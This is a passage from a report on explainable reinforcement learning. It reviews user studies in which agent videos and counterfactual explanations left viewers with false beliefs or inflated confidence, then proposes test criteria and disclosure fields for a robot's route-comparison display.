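Participants watched ten videos of the agent, then saw it in a room where it tended to fail. For each of ten questions, they chose which of three continuations came from the agent. One wrong continuation always showed a success, and the other showed a different kind of failure. There were three groups of ten participants, and the researchers chose the videos differently for each group.

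| Videos that participants watched | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random runs from the usual starting room | 4% |
| Runs containing the moments when the agent was most certain of its action | 14.6% |
| Runs that began in varied places the agent could reach | 36.4% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

All the videos were accurate, but two groups did much worse than guessing. Guessing would score about 33%, so a score of 4% suggests that participants had learned something false, not just failed to learn anything useful. These groups had seen the agent only in its usual room, where it did well, and Frost and colleagues observed that many people assumed it would do well everywhere. No group answered without seeing videos, so some participants may have held this belief from the start.

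The varied videos seemed to prevent the false belief, but participants who saw them did barely better than chance. On a second task, in which participants predicted whether the agent would succeed, the groups scored between 63% and 69%, with no significant difference.

The participants watched single runs, not pairs that began with different actions. But comparisons could easily cause the same problem if they showed the robot only at junctions where it chooses well. The test should therefore include situations where the agent does badly.

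### Confidence without better answers

Viewers can also become more confident without learning more. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) presents a method that starts from a failure, such as a car crash, and searches for a different sequence of earlier actions that would have prevented it. It selects for sequences that change few actions, change them late, and still work if chance events turn out differently. In a highway simulator, it found an alternative for 89% of 247 crashes. Every alternative prevented the crash in the original traffic, but when the other cars behaved differently, the alternatives prevented it only 85% of the time on average.

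In the user study, 60 people without special expertise learned from ten example crashes. One group saw which action to change and what the car should have done instead, while the other saw only which action to change. Both groups then tried to diagnose nine new crashes without seeing any explanations.

| | Shown the action and the alternative | Shown only the action |
|---|---|---|
| Found the action that led to the crash | 42.6% | 42.2% |
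| Found a way to prevent the crash | 17.0% | 18.5% |

Seeing the alternative did not help people, even when they had to find a way to prevent a crash. Yet those who saw it reported significantly more confidence in their understanding (p = 0.034) and rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that the chains of events may have been too complex for non-experts, and call the false confidence worrying. Their study doesn't show whether either explanation was better than none.

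Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy for other kinds of explanation too. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different goals, including one that tried to lose a life as fast as possible. For each of four kinds of explanation, 100 participants answered four questions about an agent's goal and rated their confidence in each answer. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The last two columns combine the two lowest and the two highest of the five confidence ratings.

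| Explanation | Correct overall | Correct when unconfident | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 38% | 57% |
| Text and chart of expected rewards over 40 steps | 34.9% | 35% | 37% |
| Text that names the next action | 28.7% | 33% | 28% |
| Picture that highlights what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 18% | 24% |

Only the video produced a large difference in accuracy between confident and unconfident answers. With the text that named the next action, participants were confident in 55% of their answers but got only 28% of those right. The video's result is encouraging for rollouts, although participants saw one future at a time and never had to compare two.

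In experiments outside reinforcement learning, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people accepted wrong advice from an AI system most often when they trusted it most. A display that raises trust without improving judgement could therefore lead a porter to approve more of the robot's mistakes.

Testers can measure overconfidence by asking viewers, after each question, how likely their answer is to be right, as a percentage. If viewers say 80% on average but get 50% right, they are overconfident by 30 points. Satisfaction scores can't replace this measure. In the COViz studies, many participants ranked the most effective display last.

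The result also depends on the task. Winikoff cites a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding over ordinary "why" explanations, but did help people decide who was accountable for a collision or near miss. A display that passes a test of prediction may still be unsuitable for an accident inquiry, so the test should match the viewers' task.

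Before the test starts, the person who approves the display should write down which results would lead them to reject it. Two should be enough: viewers answer less accurately than people who saw no comparison, or they are no more accurate but more confident.

### What to print beside a comparison

The display should state the choices behind it. The right-hand column gives an example for the detour and the ramp.

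| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| How the maker chose the foil | "You asked about the ramp. The robot ranks it third of four." |
| Continuation policy | "After the first step, the robot drives as it usually does." |
| Horizon | "Both simulations run until the trip ends, at most 10 steps." |
| Number of runs | "620 simulated crossings of the ramp, 62 with a slip. You see one of each kind. The detour involves no chance." |
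| Source of the simulator | "Engineers wrote the simulator and checked its slip rate against records of real crossings." |
| What the summary omits | "The totals leave out wear on the robot and delays to people in the corridor." |
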